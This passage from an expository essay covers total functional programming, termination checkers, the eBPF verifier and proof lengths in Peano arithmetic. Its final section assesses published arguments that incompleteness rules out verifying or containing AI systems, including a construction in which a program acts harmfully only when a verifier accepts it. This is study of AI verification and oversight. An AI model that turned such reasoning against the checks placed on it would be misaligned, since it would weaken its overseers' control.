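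In functional languages, programmers usually write recursive functions, which call themselves, instead of loops. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) proposed a small functional language in which every program halts. People now call this approach total functional programming, after his later paper *Total Functional Programming*.

The main rule is that a function may call itself only on a part of its input. A function given n + 1 may call itself on n, and a function given a list may call itself on what remains after removing the first item. Built-in operations must also always return something, so 0/0 is 0. Finally, a data type may not contain functions that take that type as input, because such types would make endless loops possible again.

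Turner allows nested recursion in functions with several inputs, so Ackermann's function is permitted. The inner call keeps m + 1 and reduces n + 1 to n, while both outer calls reduce m + 1 to m. Agda, a proof assistant similar to Rocq, accepts the three-line definition unchanged. Rocq requires a single input that shrinks in every call, so the programmer has to write a recursion on n inside a recursion on m.

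Merge sort splits a list into two halves, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. It halts because each half is shorter than the original list, but it fails the test. For the list 5, 2, 8, 1, the halves might be 5, 2 and 8, 1. The test doesn't count 5, 2 as a part of the list, because we cannot get it by removing items from the front.

Turner describes a "sledge-hammer" method for such cases, which adds an extra input that counts down. For merge sort, this number can start at the length of the list and fall by 1 with each level of calls. The halves get shorter every time, so the function reaches lists of one item before the count runs out. If the programmer starts the count too low, the program still halts but may return an unsorted list.

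Often there is a neater solution. Quicksort breaks the rule too, but a program that sorts the items by first arranging them in a tree follows it and makes the same comparisons. Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already follow the rule, and conjectured that the rest could be rewritten without becoming significantly slower. One of the awkward cases was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

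Total languages also make programs easier to reason about. In most languages, we can't assume that e − e = 0, because calculating e might never finish. In a total language, ordinary algebra and induction apply, and a compiler can evaluate the parts of an expression in any order without changing the answer.

Proof assistants have a stronger reason to require totality. In Agda and Rocq, a proof is a program whose type is the statement it proves. *Normalization by Evaluation for Sized Dependent Types* (Abel, Vezzosi and Winterhalter, 2017) explains that the endless program f = f could have any type, so it would count as a proof of every statement. Totality also keeps the proof checker from hanging when it reduces expressions.

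### Decreasing measures

Dafny and Lean let programmers state what gets smaller at each recursive call. For merge sort, this is the length of the list, and the programmer or the verifier must prove that both halves of a list with at least two items are shorter than the whole list. The function needs no extra input at run time.

For Ackermann's function, the measure is the pair (m, n). We compare pairs by their first numbers and, if those are equal, by their second. The call ack(m + 1, n) lowers the second number and keeps the first. The outer call lowers the first number, so the pair gets smaller however large the second number becomes. In Dafny, the programmer can write this measure as "decreases m, n".

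Turner decided against letting programmers choose their own measures, because the compiler would then have to check proofs. The customer would again be relying on proof-carrying code, and the axioms would again determine which programs pass. Even the stricter rules don't avoid proofs altogether. Veldhuizen proves that translating a program into a restricted language that captures some property amounts to proving that the program has that property. For example, when we choose the starting count for merge sort, we rely on an argument about how deeply the calls can nest.

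### Size-change termination

A checker can sometimes find the argument without help. *The Size-Change Principle for Program Termination*, by Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram, states the principle behind one method: a program halts on every input if every infinite sequence of calls would make some value decrease infinitely often, which is impossible for whole numbers and the lengths of lists.

The checker records, for each call, which inputs stay the same or get smaller. In Ackermann's function, some calls lower m, and the others keep m the same and lower n. An endless sequence of calls would either lower m infinitely many times or, from some point on, lower n at every call. Neither m nor n can fall forever, so the function halts.

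The method also handles inputs that change places:

> f(x, y) = 0 if x or y is 0, and otherwise f(y, x − 1).

Starting from f(3, 5), the calls are f(5, 2), f(2, 4), f(4, 1), f(1, 3) and f(3, 0). The first input goes up and down, but each number falls by 1 every second call as it moves between the two places.

The check always finishes, although it can take exponential time. It fails to recognize some simple halting programs, such as one that counts up from i to n, because neither i nor n gets smaller. A programmer could supply the measure n − i, which does get smaller.

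| Rule | Ackermann's function | Merge sort | Length of Goodstein sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded loops | impossible | after rewriting | impossible |
| Structural recursion on numbers and lists | accepted | after rewriting | impossible |
| Measures in Lean | accepted | accepted | accepted, with ordinals as the measure |
| Size-change check using whole-number sizes | accepted | accepted if the checker knows the halves are shorter | impossible |

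The last column follows from the limits of PA. Structural recursion on numbers and lists defines the functions of System T, which are the functions PA can prove total. PA can also prove that every program passing this size-change check halts, so no program for the Goodstein lengths can pass. Turner notes that structural recursion can define functions that System T cannot if the language allows trees with infinitely many branches.

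### Loops in the Linux kernel

The verifier for eBPF programs in the Linux kernel applies much stricter rules. Linux has included eBPF since December 2014, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024). As in Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy, the original rules allowed only forward jumps, so to repeat something ten times, the compiler had to write out the instructions ten times. Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* warns that this was risky when the number of repetitions came from the data, such as a length in a packet header.

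Since Linux 5.3, programs may contain loops if the verifier can determine that they end. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains that the verifier follows the loop pass by pass and tracks the range of possible values in each register. It doesn't look for a decreasing measure. eBPF Docs gives the example of a loop with up to 100 passes, 20 instructions and a few branches, which uses a few thousand instructions of the verifier's limit.

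That allowance is 1 million analysed instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *bpf design QA*. If the verifier reaches the limit, it rejects the program. A commenter in LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"* points out that the limit is also why the verifier itself always halts. Programs loaded by users without special privileges may contain at most 4,096 instructions.

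The verifier therefore rejects some programs that obviously halt. If a loop has 20 instructions and always runs 100,000 times, the verifier would have to follow 2 million instructions, twice the limit, although a one-line induction proves that the loop ends. Programs without loops can also exceed the limit. Twenty yes-or-no tests in a row create 1,048,576 paths, which is too many unless the verifier can treat some as equivalent.

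*Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reports that most programs never reach the limit, but that the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly have to adjust their code, for example by reducing the number of branches or splitting a program into several. PA could easily prove that the rejected programs in these examples halt. But the strict limit ensures that the programs the kernel accepts finish quickly, which a language with nested loops doesn't guarantee.

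### The missing interpreter

An interpreter takes the text of a program and an input, runs the program and returns its answer. An interpreter for a total language always halts, because every program it runs does, but we can't write it in the language itself. McBride (2003), in *on termination*, shows this with a short version of the diagonal program. Number the programs, and suppose that the language contains an interpreter, eval. Then it also contains this program:

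> evil(n) = 1 + eval(n, n)

If this program has the number 666, then eval(666, 666) is evil(666), so evil(666) = 1 + evil(666), which is impossible.

We can add eval to the language and get a larger total language, but the larger language needs a new interpreter of its own, and so on. Turner thought programmers could accept this series of languages. They can still write a compiler for a total language in that language, because a compiler translates a program without running it.

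*Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) describes using Claude to write proofs about a system that has only primitive recursive functions and so cannot define its own interpreter. Without being asked, Claude wrote a machine that takes a number of steps as an extra input and runs a program for that many steps. It then had to show that there was always a number of steps large enough for the program to finish. Claude got stuck until Coquand suggested an existing method, which builds, for each function f, another function that gives enough steps for any input to f. No single function in the system can do this for every f, because combining it with the machine would produce a full interpreter.

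### An interpreter for F-omega

Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, wrote an interpreter for F-omega in F-omega, an extension of System F in which every program halts. This is consistent with McBride's argument because their interpreter takes typed code, not numbers or text. In F-omega, the type of a program's code depends on the type of the program. If a function takes numbers, its code has the type "code of a function on numbers", which is not a number, so the function can't take its own code as input. The diagonal program needs to do that in eval(n, n), so the type checker can reject it.

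*A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016) argues that Brown and Palsberg's definition of an interpreter is too permissive. Almost any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter that meets it. The code of a program can essentially be a pair whose first part is a number that identifies the program and whose second part is the fully evaluated program. The "interpreter" then just returns the second part.

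A practical interpreter receives a program as text, checks its types and reports an error if they are wrong. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) assumes that the interpreter checks types itself, and that we can combine a program's code with an input to get new code. Every program's code now has the same type, so the diagonal argument applies again, and F-omega can't contain such an interpreter. A customer who wants to run programs that arrive as text over a network needs one, and has to write it in another language.

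### Shorter programs outside the language

Programs in a total language can also be much longer than equivalent programs in a general-purpose language. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for any total language L and any computable function f, some function that can be programmed in L has a general-purpose program of some length n but no program in L of length f(n) or less.

Suppose we want the program in L to have more than 2^(2^n) symbols when the other has n. Choose a number m and write this program in the general-purpose language:

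```
on input i:
    list all programs in L with at most 2^(2^m) symbols
    if the list has a program number i,
        run it on i and return its answer plus 1
    otherwise return 0
```

This program always halts, because every program in L halts. It computes a different function from every program on the list, so any program in L that computes the same function needs more than 2^(2^m) symbols. Such a program exists if L lets us store answers in a table, because only finitely many answers differ from 0.

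The general-purpose program consists of the digits of m and a fixed text that includes an interpreter for L. If the fixed text has 10,000 symbols and m is 20,000, the program has 10,005 symbols. The shortest equivalent program in L has more than 2^(2^20,000) symbols.

This function is artificial, and *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) concedes that the theorem guarantees only that some bad case exists. The post's practical example is the greatest common divisor, which we can find by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. In System T, recursion must count down by ones, so the program needs a timer, which makes it slower and more complicated. An AI system could rewrite programs this way, but the customer would still have to run the slower versions.

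According to the post, both problems arise because a total language builds the proof of halting into the program. With proof-carrying code, the proof is separate, and the customer can discard it after checking. A customer who accepts a proof that every program in L halts can therefore run the 10,005-symbol program.

### Programs that are meant to run forever

A language in which every program halts can still be useful for writing an operating system or a web server. Such a system should not halt, but it should reply to each request after finitely many steps, a property programmers call *productivity*.

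Turner treats an operating system as a function that turns a stream of requests into a stream of replies. The streams may be infinite, so the language keeps such *codata* separate from ordinary data, which is always finite. A function that produces a stream may call itself without reducing its input, but it must produce an item before each call. For example, this function lists the whole numbers from n upwards:

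> count(n) = n, followed by count(n + 1)

The program never needs to build the whole list. It calculates as many items as the user asks for, each in finitely many steps. Telford and Turner, in *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, require the compiler to check that streams are productive, just as it checks that recursion on ordinary data ends.

A program that lists only the numbers passing some test can break the rule. If no further number passes, it searches forever without producing anything. Turner found this problem in a well-known program for listing the primes. Euclid proved that there is always another prime, but the compiler's check doesn't use this fact, so the programmer has to add a limit on how far away the next prime can be. One possible limit comes from the theorem that there is always a prime between n and 2n when n is at least 2.

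Productivity can be hard to prove even for short programs. In *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes*, Gibbons (2025) discusses a program by Richard Bird that uses the list of primes to calculate that same list. Bird's textbook asks readers to prove that the program works, but Gibbons points out that the book's hint is wrong.

Incompleteness also applies to productivity. A server is productive if for every n there is a step by which it has answered request n, provided that the request arrives. This has the same logical form as totality and as Turing's question of whether a machine prints infinitely many digits. For example, PA cannot prove that a server is productive if the server runs the consistency watcher on n before answering request n.

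## Time limits, bounded inputs and the length of proofs

Total languages guarantee halting by restricting what programmers can write. A customer can instead accept programs in any language and limit how long they run or which inputs they receive.

### Stopping a program after a set number of steps

Let p be any program, and let f be a function that PA can prove total. We can combine them as follows:

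```
on input n:
    compute f(n) and call the result t
    run p on n for at most t steps
    if p has halted, return its answer
    otherwise return 0
```

PA proves that this program halts on every input, whatever p does. The first line finishes because we can compute f with a program that PA proves total. For the second line, the proof uses induction on the number of steps: running p for 0 steps takes no time, and if we can run p for s steps, we can run it for s + 1. One of the last two lines then returns an answer.

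If p always halts within f(n) steps, the new program never runs out of time and gives the same answers as p. So every total program whose running time stays below a provably total function has an equivalent that PA proves total. The limit can be large, because the program counts only the steps that p takes. Even a limit of 2ⁿ is easy to compute, since in binary it is a 1 followed by n zeros.

A step limit does not help with the Goodstein program, because its running time grows faster than every function that PA can prove total. With a limit of 10^30 steps, the program would return 0 for every number from 4 upwards.

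Returning the message "out of time" is safer than returning a 0 that looks like an answer. If PA proves that p is partially correct, it also proves that the limited program always returns either a right answer or "out of time". PA may still be unable to prove that "out of time" never appears.

### The consistency watcher with a limit

The watcher checks the numbers from 0 to n, loops forever if one of them codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and otherwise returns 0. Checking one number is quick, so a limit of 2^(n+1000) steps leaves plenty of time for all n + 1 checks. PA can prove this, and it can also prove what the limited watcher does in each case:

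- If PA is consistent, the limited watcher returns 0 on every input.
- If PA is inconsistent, some number k codes a proof of 0 = 1, and the limited watcher returns "out of time" on k and on every larger input.

The claim that the limited watcher never runs out of time is therefore equivalent to PA's consistency statement. PA proves that the limited watcher halts on every input, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the limited watcher is correct, meaning that it always returns 0.

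The result depends on the default answer. If the limited watcher returns 0 when it runs out of time, it returns 0 whether or not PA is consistent, so PA can prove that it always returns 0. This is a complete proof for a customer whose specification is "return 0", but not for one whose specification is "do the same as the original watcher", because PA still cannot prove that the original always halts.

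The claim that a program always halts within its time limit is still logically simpler than the claim that it eventually halts on every input. "p halts within f(n) steps on every input n" is a purely "for every" statement, so a customer who receives a proof of it needs to trust only that the theory used in the proof is consistent.

A programmer can replace the watcher with "return 0", but some correctness problems may not have such a simple workaround. Some tasks require a program to find an answer that passes a quick test and is not much longer than the input. For example, given a number, the program must either report that the number is prime or find a factor. A program can try every answer up to the permitted length, and PA can prove that this search ends. To prove the program correct, we must also show that every input has an answer that passes.

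Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, conjectures that for every theory there is a task of this kind that always has an answer, although the theory cannot prove that it does, however we define the test. If he is right, rewriting the program would not help, because the difficulty would lie in the task itself. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would also settle the open question of whether P = NP.

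### Finitely many inputs

Suppose a customer will run p only on inputs from 0 to N, and p halts on all of them. Then for each of these inputs, PA has a separate proof that p halts on it, as Case and Ralston confirm.

We can combine these N + 1 proofs with a proof that every number up to N is one of 0, 1, …, N. Together they prove that p halts on every input up to N. The combined proof uses no induction, so it works even in Robinson's arithmetic.

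Despite incompleteness, we can therefore prove, in principle, any true claim that a program halts on every input in a given finite set. This applies to every total program, including the diagonal program. It also applies to true claims about the program's answers on those inputs, if a calculation can check each answer.

If the claim is false, however, some run goes on forever, and we may be unable to prove that it does. A fixed amount of memory removes this problem too. If a machine with S possible states has not halted after S steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will never halt, so following a run for S steps shows whether it halts.

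S also gives us a step limit that never stops a run that would have halted, but the limit is too large to use, even for small machines. Ignoring the processor's registers, a machine with 1,000 bytes of memory has 256^1000 states, a number with 2,409 digits.

### Why we still need induction

The Anthropic proofs cover inputs under 64 MB on a machine with fixed memory, so in principle they could have covered each input separately. Even at one line per input, the number of lines would have more than 150 million digits, while the number of lines Claude wrote has nine digits by OpenNET's count.

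Faster computers would not make the case-by-case method practical. A computer that had been checking a billion billion files per second since the beginning of the universe would have finished every file of up to 14 bytes, but not every 15-byte file.

Induction can prove that a program halts without checking each input separately. If x and y are 64-bit numbers, Hoare's division program has 2^128 possible inputs, which is a 39-digit number. The induction proof that it halts takes a few paragraphs and covers numbers of every size. Because there are finitely many 64-bit inputs, a proof could check each one without using induction, but we need induction for a proof short enough to write down.

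A short proof can even cover runs that no computer could finish. The Goodstein sequence starting from 4 is far too long to write out, but PA has a proof of manageable length that the Goodstein program halts on every input below 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

To find this proof, we write 2^65,536 as a tower of five 2s. Replacing each 2 with ω gives a tower of five omegas, so every smaller starting number has an ordinal below that tower. PA can prove that every decreasing sequence of ordinals below this tower eventually ends. This one proof covers all these starting numbers, although no PA proof covers every whole number.

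### How much an extra axiom can save

A stronger theory can also shorten proofs of statements that a weaker theory already proves. Consider this sentence, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros:

> PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols.

Suppose PA had such a proof. PA could then also prove that the proof exists, which would refute the sentence. PA would therefore prove and refute the same sentence. So if PA is consistent, the sentence is true.

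PA can prove the sentence by checking that no text shorter than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it. Since the sentence is true, any PA proof of it has at least that many symbols. But if we add the axiom "PA is consistent", we can formalize the argument in the previous paragraph, which gives a proof short enough for a person to read.

In 1936 Gödel claimed that such reductions in proof length occur whenever we move from one order of arithmetic to the next. Third-order arithmetic, for example, extends second-order arithmetic with variables for sets of sets of numbers. Buss's precise version of the claim, in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, is that no computable function of the length of a statement's shortest proof in the higher-order theory can bound the length of its shortest proof in the lower-order theory, even if we consider only statements that both theories prove.

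Gödel measured a proof's length by its number of steps, and he never published a proof of his claim. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the version that counts symbols. The version that counts steps is harder to prove because a single step can contain a formula of any length. Rohit Parikh and Jan Krajíček proved it for languages whose function symbols each take only one input. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for arithmetic with the usual symbols for addition and multiplication.

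Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem also covers the addition of a single axiom. Let T be a theory that contains PA and has checkable proofs, and let α be a sentence that T cannot prove:

> There is no computable function f such that every theorem of T with a proof of length n in T plus α has a proof of length at most f(n) in T alone.

We can prove this by using the shorter proofs to decide something undecidable:

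1. Suppose that there is such an f. For any sentence ψ, T plus α has a short proof of "α or ψ", because α is an axiom. We can calculate the length of this proof, n.
2. If T proves "α or ψ", it has a proof of length at most f(n). By checking all texts up to that length, we can decide whether T proves "α or ψ".
3. T proves "α or ψ" exactly when T plus the axiom "α is false" proves ψ. We can therefore decide which sentences this second theory proves.
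4. The second theory is consistent, because T cannot prove α. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent theory that contains PA, so f cannot exist.

The theorem guarantees enormously shorter proofs for some statements, but not for the ones a customer needs. Its proof uses statements of the form "α or ψ", and a customer who already accepts α learns nothing new from them. The reduction in length is also limited when the claim is about finitely many inputs on a machine with fixed memory. If such a claim is true, writing out all the runs proves it, and we can calculate in advance how long that proof could be, though it would be far too long to be useful.

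### Proving that there is no short contradiction

The consistency watcher provides a more precise test of how long proofs about bounded inputs must be. If the length of a PA proof is the number of binary digits in its code, the watcher halts on all inputs with up to n binary digits exactly when PA has no proof of 0 = 1 of length n or less. Checking every candidate proof separately takes about 2ⁿ checks.

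In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether PA and similar theories have much shorter proofs of such statements. He had shown that the proofs must have length at least n^ε, where ε is a fixed positive number that may be small. Pudlák later found proofs whose length is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, for theories that include PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. If n is 1,000, the number of candidates has 302 digits, whereas a fixed power such as n³ is only a billion.

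Friedman's lower bound uses the sentence "This sentence has no proof of length n or less", which is much like the googolplex sentence above. If the theory is consistent, any proof of this sentence must be longer than n. The sentence follows by a short argument from the claim that the theory has no short contradictions, so a proof of that claim can't be too short either.

To prove the upper bound, Pudlák uses the fact that a proof of length n contains only formulas of limited size, and so with a limited number of layers of "for every" and "there is". PA can define truth for sentences with a limited number of layers, though not for all arithmetical sentences at once. It can then prove, line by line, that everything in such a proof is true, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1. The hard part is to keep the truth definition, and the proofs about it, from growing too quickly with n.

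The proofs become shorter if we add the axiom "PA is consistent". This axiom rules out contradictions of every length, so we only have to substitute a particular n, and the proof's length grows with the number of digits in n. Pudlák points out that this gives another way to prove Gödel's second theorem, because if PA could prove its own consistency, these proofs would be shorter than Friedman's lower bound allows.

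| Theory that gives the proof | It shows that there is no contradiction up to length n in | Length of the shortest proof |
|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | at least n^ε, at most polynomial in n |
| PA plus "PA is consistent" | PA | about the number of digits in n |
| PA | PA plus "PA is consistent" | at most exponential in n; conjectured to exceed every polynomial |

Inputs of up to 64 MB have up to about 537 million binary digits. If Pudlák's polynomial were n², PA would need nearly 3·10^17 symbols to prove that the watcher halts on all of them. With the extra axiom, the proof would be a fixed text with a 30-digit binary number inserted. A proof of polynomial length is far shorter than a check of every case, but it can still be too long to use.

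The last row of the table is partly a conjecture. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that checking every candidate gives proofs of exponential length. Pudlák conjectures more generally that if a theory T proves that a theory S is consistent, S has no polynomial-length proofs that T is free of short contradictions.

Proving this would be extremely difficult, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could decide whether each such statement is true. A theory could then take the true ones as axioms, each padded with enough extra symbols for a checker to recognize it quickly, and so have polynomial-length proofs of them all.

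Adding an axiom that PA cannot prove does not always make the proofs long. PA cannot prove a certain weakened consistency statement, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* shows that PA still has polynomial-length proofs when the other theory is PA plus that statement. Pudlák reports another example, which Pavel Hrubeš built from a self-referential sentence.

The conjecture matters to a customer who trusts PA but receives a proof in a stronger system such as Lean. The customer might need to know only that Lean has no contradiction of about the same length as the proof, not that it has none at all. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a hypothetical sceptic called Ulphia, who takes this attitude to PA and trusts only a weaker system. If the conjecture is right, any proof that Ulphia accepts can rule out only contradictions much shorter than that proof.

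Similarly, a PA proof that no Lean proof of up to a billion symbols ends in a contradiction might need far more than a billion symbols. But the conjecture is about how proof length grows with n, so it doesn't give the length for any particular n.

### Proof lengths in practice

Published figures for verified software are very different from those in these theorems. For example, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of C.

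| Software | Length of the proof |
|---|---|
| CompCert compiler | 8 lines per line of code |
| seL4 kernel | 23 lines per line of code |
| Typical program in the Anthropic project | 33 lines per machine instruction |

These ratios are not directly comparable, because the projects proved different properties in different ways. But every proof has far fewer lines than its program has possible inputs. The CompCert and seL4 proofs were still so long that they took experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects language models to make such work much cheaper, since a model can keep trying until the checker accepts its proof.

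The published accounts of these projects do not describe any program whose proof became short enough only after someone added a stronger axiom. This is only weak evidence that such programs are rare, because the projects used proof assistants that already have strong axioms, and nobody seems to have rewritten the proofs in PA to compare their lengths. The arguments themselves are better evidence, since most of these programs halt for reasons that need only ordinary induction, and a stronger theory would do little to shorten their proofs.

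## Arguments that incompleteness rules out verified AI software

Several authors have argued from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that nobody can fully verify AI software or control a very capable AI system. Many of these arguments show that no single method can correctly judge every program, but a customer who asks for a proof with each program doesn't need such a method.

### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is *behavioural* if it depends only on which inputs the program halts on and what answers it gives. "Returns 0 on every input" is a behavioural property. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because a longer program can compute the same function. Rice's theorem is:

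> If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

To prove this, suppose that an algorithm could do it for some property. We can assume that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property, since otherwise we can use the opposite property. Let g be a program that has the property. For any program p and input x, we can write:

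```
on input n:
    run p on x and discard the answer
    run g on n and return its answer
```

If p halts on x, this program computes the same function as g, so it has the property. If p runs forever on x, the new program never halts, so it lacks the property. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume a "judge", a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They illustrate this with a system that runs the verifier on its own code, then produces an unacceptable output if the verifier accepts it and only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects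 it.

But suppose the verifier may reject good systems and only has to avoid accepting bad ones. It can then reject this system, which then behaves acceptably. The customer loses one harmless program, but the verifier accepts no harmful ones. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program, but not one that accepts only programs with valid proofs.

### Predicting harm

The best-known argument of this kind is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could decide if running a given program on given data will harm people. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, they consider a program that simulates another program p on input x and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful step only if p halts on x,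 so an algorithm that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible. They define containment as a strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. Their proof doesn't rule out strategies that, like proof-carrying code, also stop some harmless programs.

They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that it can't help with superintelligence, because such a machine would use a programming language that can express every algorithm and would take the state of the world as its input. The language doesn't prevent verification, since we can write Hoare's division program in any such language and prove it correct.

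The proof also assumes that the machine can simulate every program and that its language includes a harmful operation. Being able to simulate other programs doesn't by itself make a machine impossible to verify. For example, the correctness theorem for Claude's verified Python interpreter also covers programs that loop forever. If an interpreter has no harmful operation, no program it simulates can make it perform one. Dealing with the whole world is a more serious difficulty, because someone has to define harm and predict what causes it.

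Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, allow an AI system to decline to answer. They still find that three goals conflict under strict definitions: the system never makes a false claim, people assume that it never does, and it always does at least as well as a human. A variant of the halting-problem argument shows how such a conflict can arise:

```
on any input:
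    ask the AI system whether this program halts
    if it answers "yes", loop forever
    otherwise halt
```

Suppose the system always responds, even if only to decline. If it answers "yes" or "no", it is wrong, so a system that never makes false claims must decline. The program then halts. A person who trusts the system can work out that the program halts, and so can answer a question the system can't. But few customers need a program like this one, which depends on the system's own answer.

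Other arguments are about predicting what an AI system will do, which verification doesn't require. For example, we can prove that a program always returns a sorted list without knowing which list it will return. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, gives incompleteness as one of five reasons why complete control, which includes being able to predict everything the system does, is unattainable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will be unpredictable.

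### A complexity threshold for proofs

Hasan argued in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (April 2026) that no fixed verifier can certify all acceptable behaviour once that behaviour is complex enough. The argument is about instances, not whole programs. An *instance* is a string x that records one input, the AI system's output, and the policy the output must follow. For a self-driving car, the input might describe nearby vehicles, the output might be a braking command, and the policy might set a minimum stopping distance.

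The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most strings of a million bits have a complexity close to a million, because there are too few short programs to print them all.

Hasan assumes that the verifier uses a sound theory T whose proofs a program can list, and that T can express statements about compliance and complexity. Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of all strings of that length comply with their policies. There are then compliant instances of arbitrarily high complexity. The theorem is:

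> For every large enough n, T proves no statement of the form "x complies with its policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Suppose that T proves such a statement for some large n.
2. Write a program that goes through T's proofs until it finds one of a statement of this form for that n, and then prints the string x.
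3. The program consists of a fixed text and the digits of n. If the fixed text takes 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits.
4. The complexity of x is therefore at most about 10,020. But T is sound and has proved that it is greater than 1,000,000, which is a contradiction.

Hasan's conclusion that T cannot certify every compliant instance above some level of complexity doesn't follow. T may be unable to prove that x is complex, but a customer doesn't need that proof. Suppose the policy limits a car's speed to 50, and the instance includes a speed of 40 and a million random bits of sensor data. T can easily prove that 40 is at most 50, even if it can't prove that the data is complex. Whenever a finite calculation can settle whether an output complies, the record of that calculation is a proof, however complex the instance is.

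Incompleteness does limit the verification of some policies, such as "the output is a program that halts on every input". High complexity isn't the cause, since the diagonal program is short and Peano arithmetic can't prove that it halts on every input.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output. This is sensible, because a proof about a single output is usually much easier to find than a proof about all possible outputs, but it wouldn't avoid the supposed limit. Hasan defines a verifier as a program that checks proofs in T, so if T had no proof for some instance, the AI system would have none to attach.

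Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, also uses Kolmogorov complexity. He defines a system's certainty as 1 minus its worst error rate on any input, and its scope as the complexity of its set of inputs plus that of its set of outputs. He conjectures that certainty multiplied by scope cannot exceed some constant.

Floridi says that k in the formula is less than 1. Complexity is a whole number of bits, so any system whose scope is at least 1 would have a certainty below 1. That would include even the pocket calculator, which Floridi gives as an example of an infallible system with a narrow scope. The conjecture covers only "sufficiently expressive" systems, so it needs a definition of that phrase that excludes systems like the calculator.

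### A theorem that a system cannot produce

In a September 2026 draft, *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono argues that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system has a theorem it can't produce by itself. The supposed theorem is that the system has limits. Buono applies this to AI systems, formal verifiers and even legal systems.

Buono models a system as a finite set of rules for rewriting expressions. For example, one rule might replace 0 + x with x, and another might replace (x + 1) + y with (x + y) + 1. Neither rule applies to a + b if a and b are symbols that the rules don't mention, so a + b stays unchanged. Buono claims that the system can't prove this, because its rules apply to expressions and not to the rules themselves. A self-referential sentence then states that the system can't prove such facts.

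But a theory such as PA can code rules as numbers and reason about them, and it can easily prove that neither of these two rules applies to a + b. Buono also treats what a system can derive as decidable because we can list all derivations. We can list PA's theorems, but no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is one of them.

Buono correctly notes that Gödel's usual argument would also yield an unprovable sentence. But Gödel's theorem limits what a fixed theory can prove. A language model isn't limited to writing theorems of one theory, so it can write down the unprovable sentence and then prove it in a stronger theory.

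### Translation into Lean

A proof can help a customer only if its formal statement means what the customer intended. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (October 2026) that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is harder than the halting problem.

Their example is a text that describes an equation with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest number for which the equation has no whole-number solution. The text then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and includes the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every number, then n and r don't exist and there is nothing to translate.

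For any program p, we can choose the equation so that it has a solution for n exactly when p halts on n. Then the number the text defines is the first input on which p runs forever, which exists only if p is not total. A translator that always correctly determined whether such a text made sense could therefore decide which programs are total, which even a perfect halting-decider couldn't do.

Bastounis and colleagues also make the stronger claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Some undecidable problems have a program that may change its answer but eventually settles on the right one. For the halting problem, the program outputs "no" until the run halts, then "yes". Harder problems need several such processes, one inside another. Bastounis and colleagues claim that no finite number of these processes is enough for a translator that, for every text, either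 translates it faithfully or reports that no faithful translation exists.

Lean's checker might not catch the mistake. Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so r would equal 1 and Lean would accept the equation, even though the original text was meaningless.

For a formal specification, the author can avoid the problem by proving that the number exists before using it. The customer can require such proofs, so nobody needs a translator that works for every possible text.

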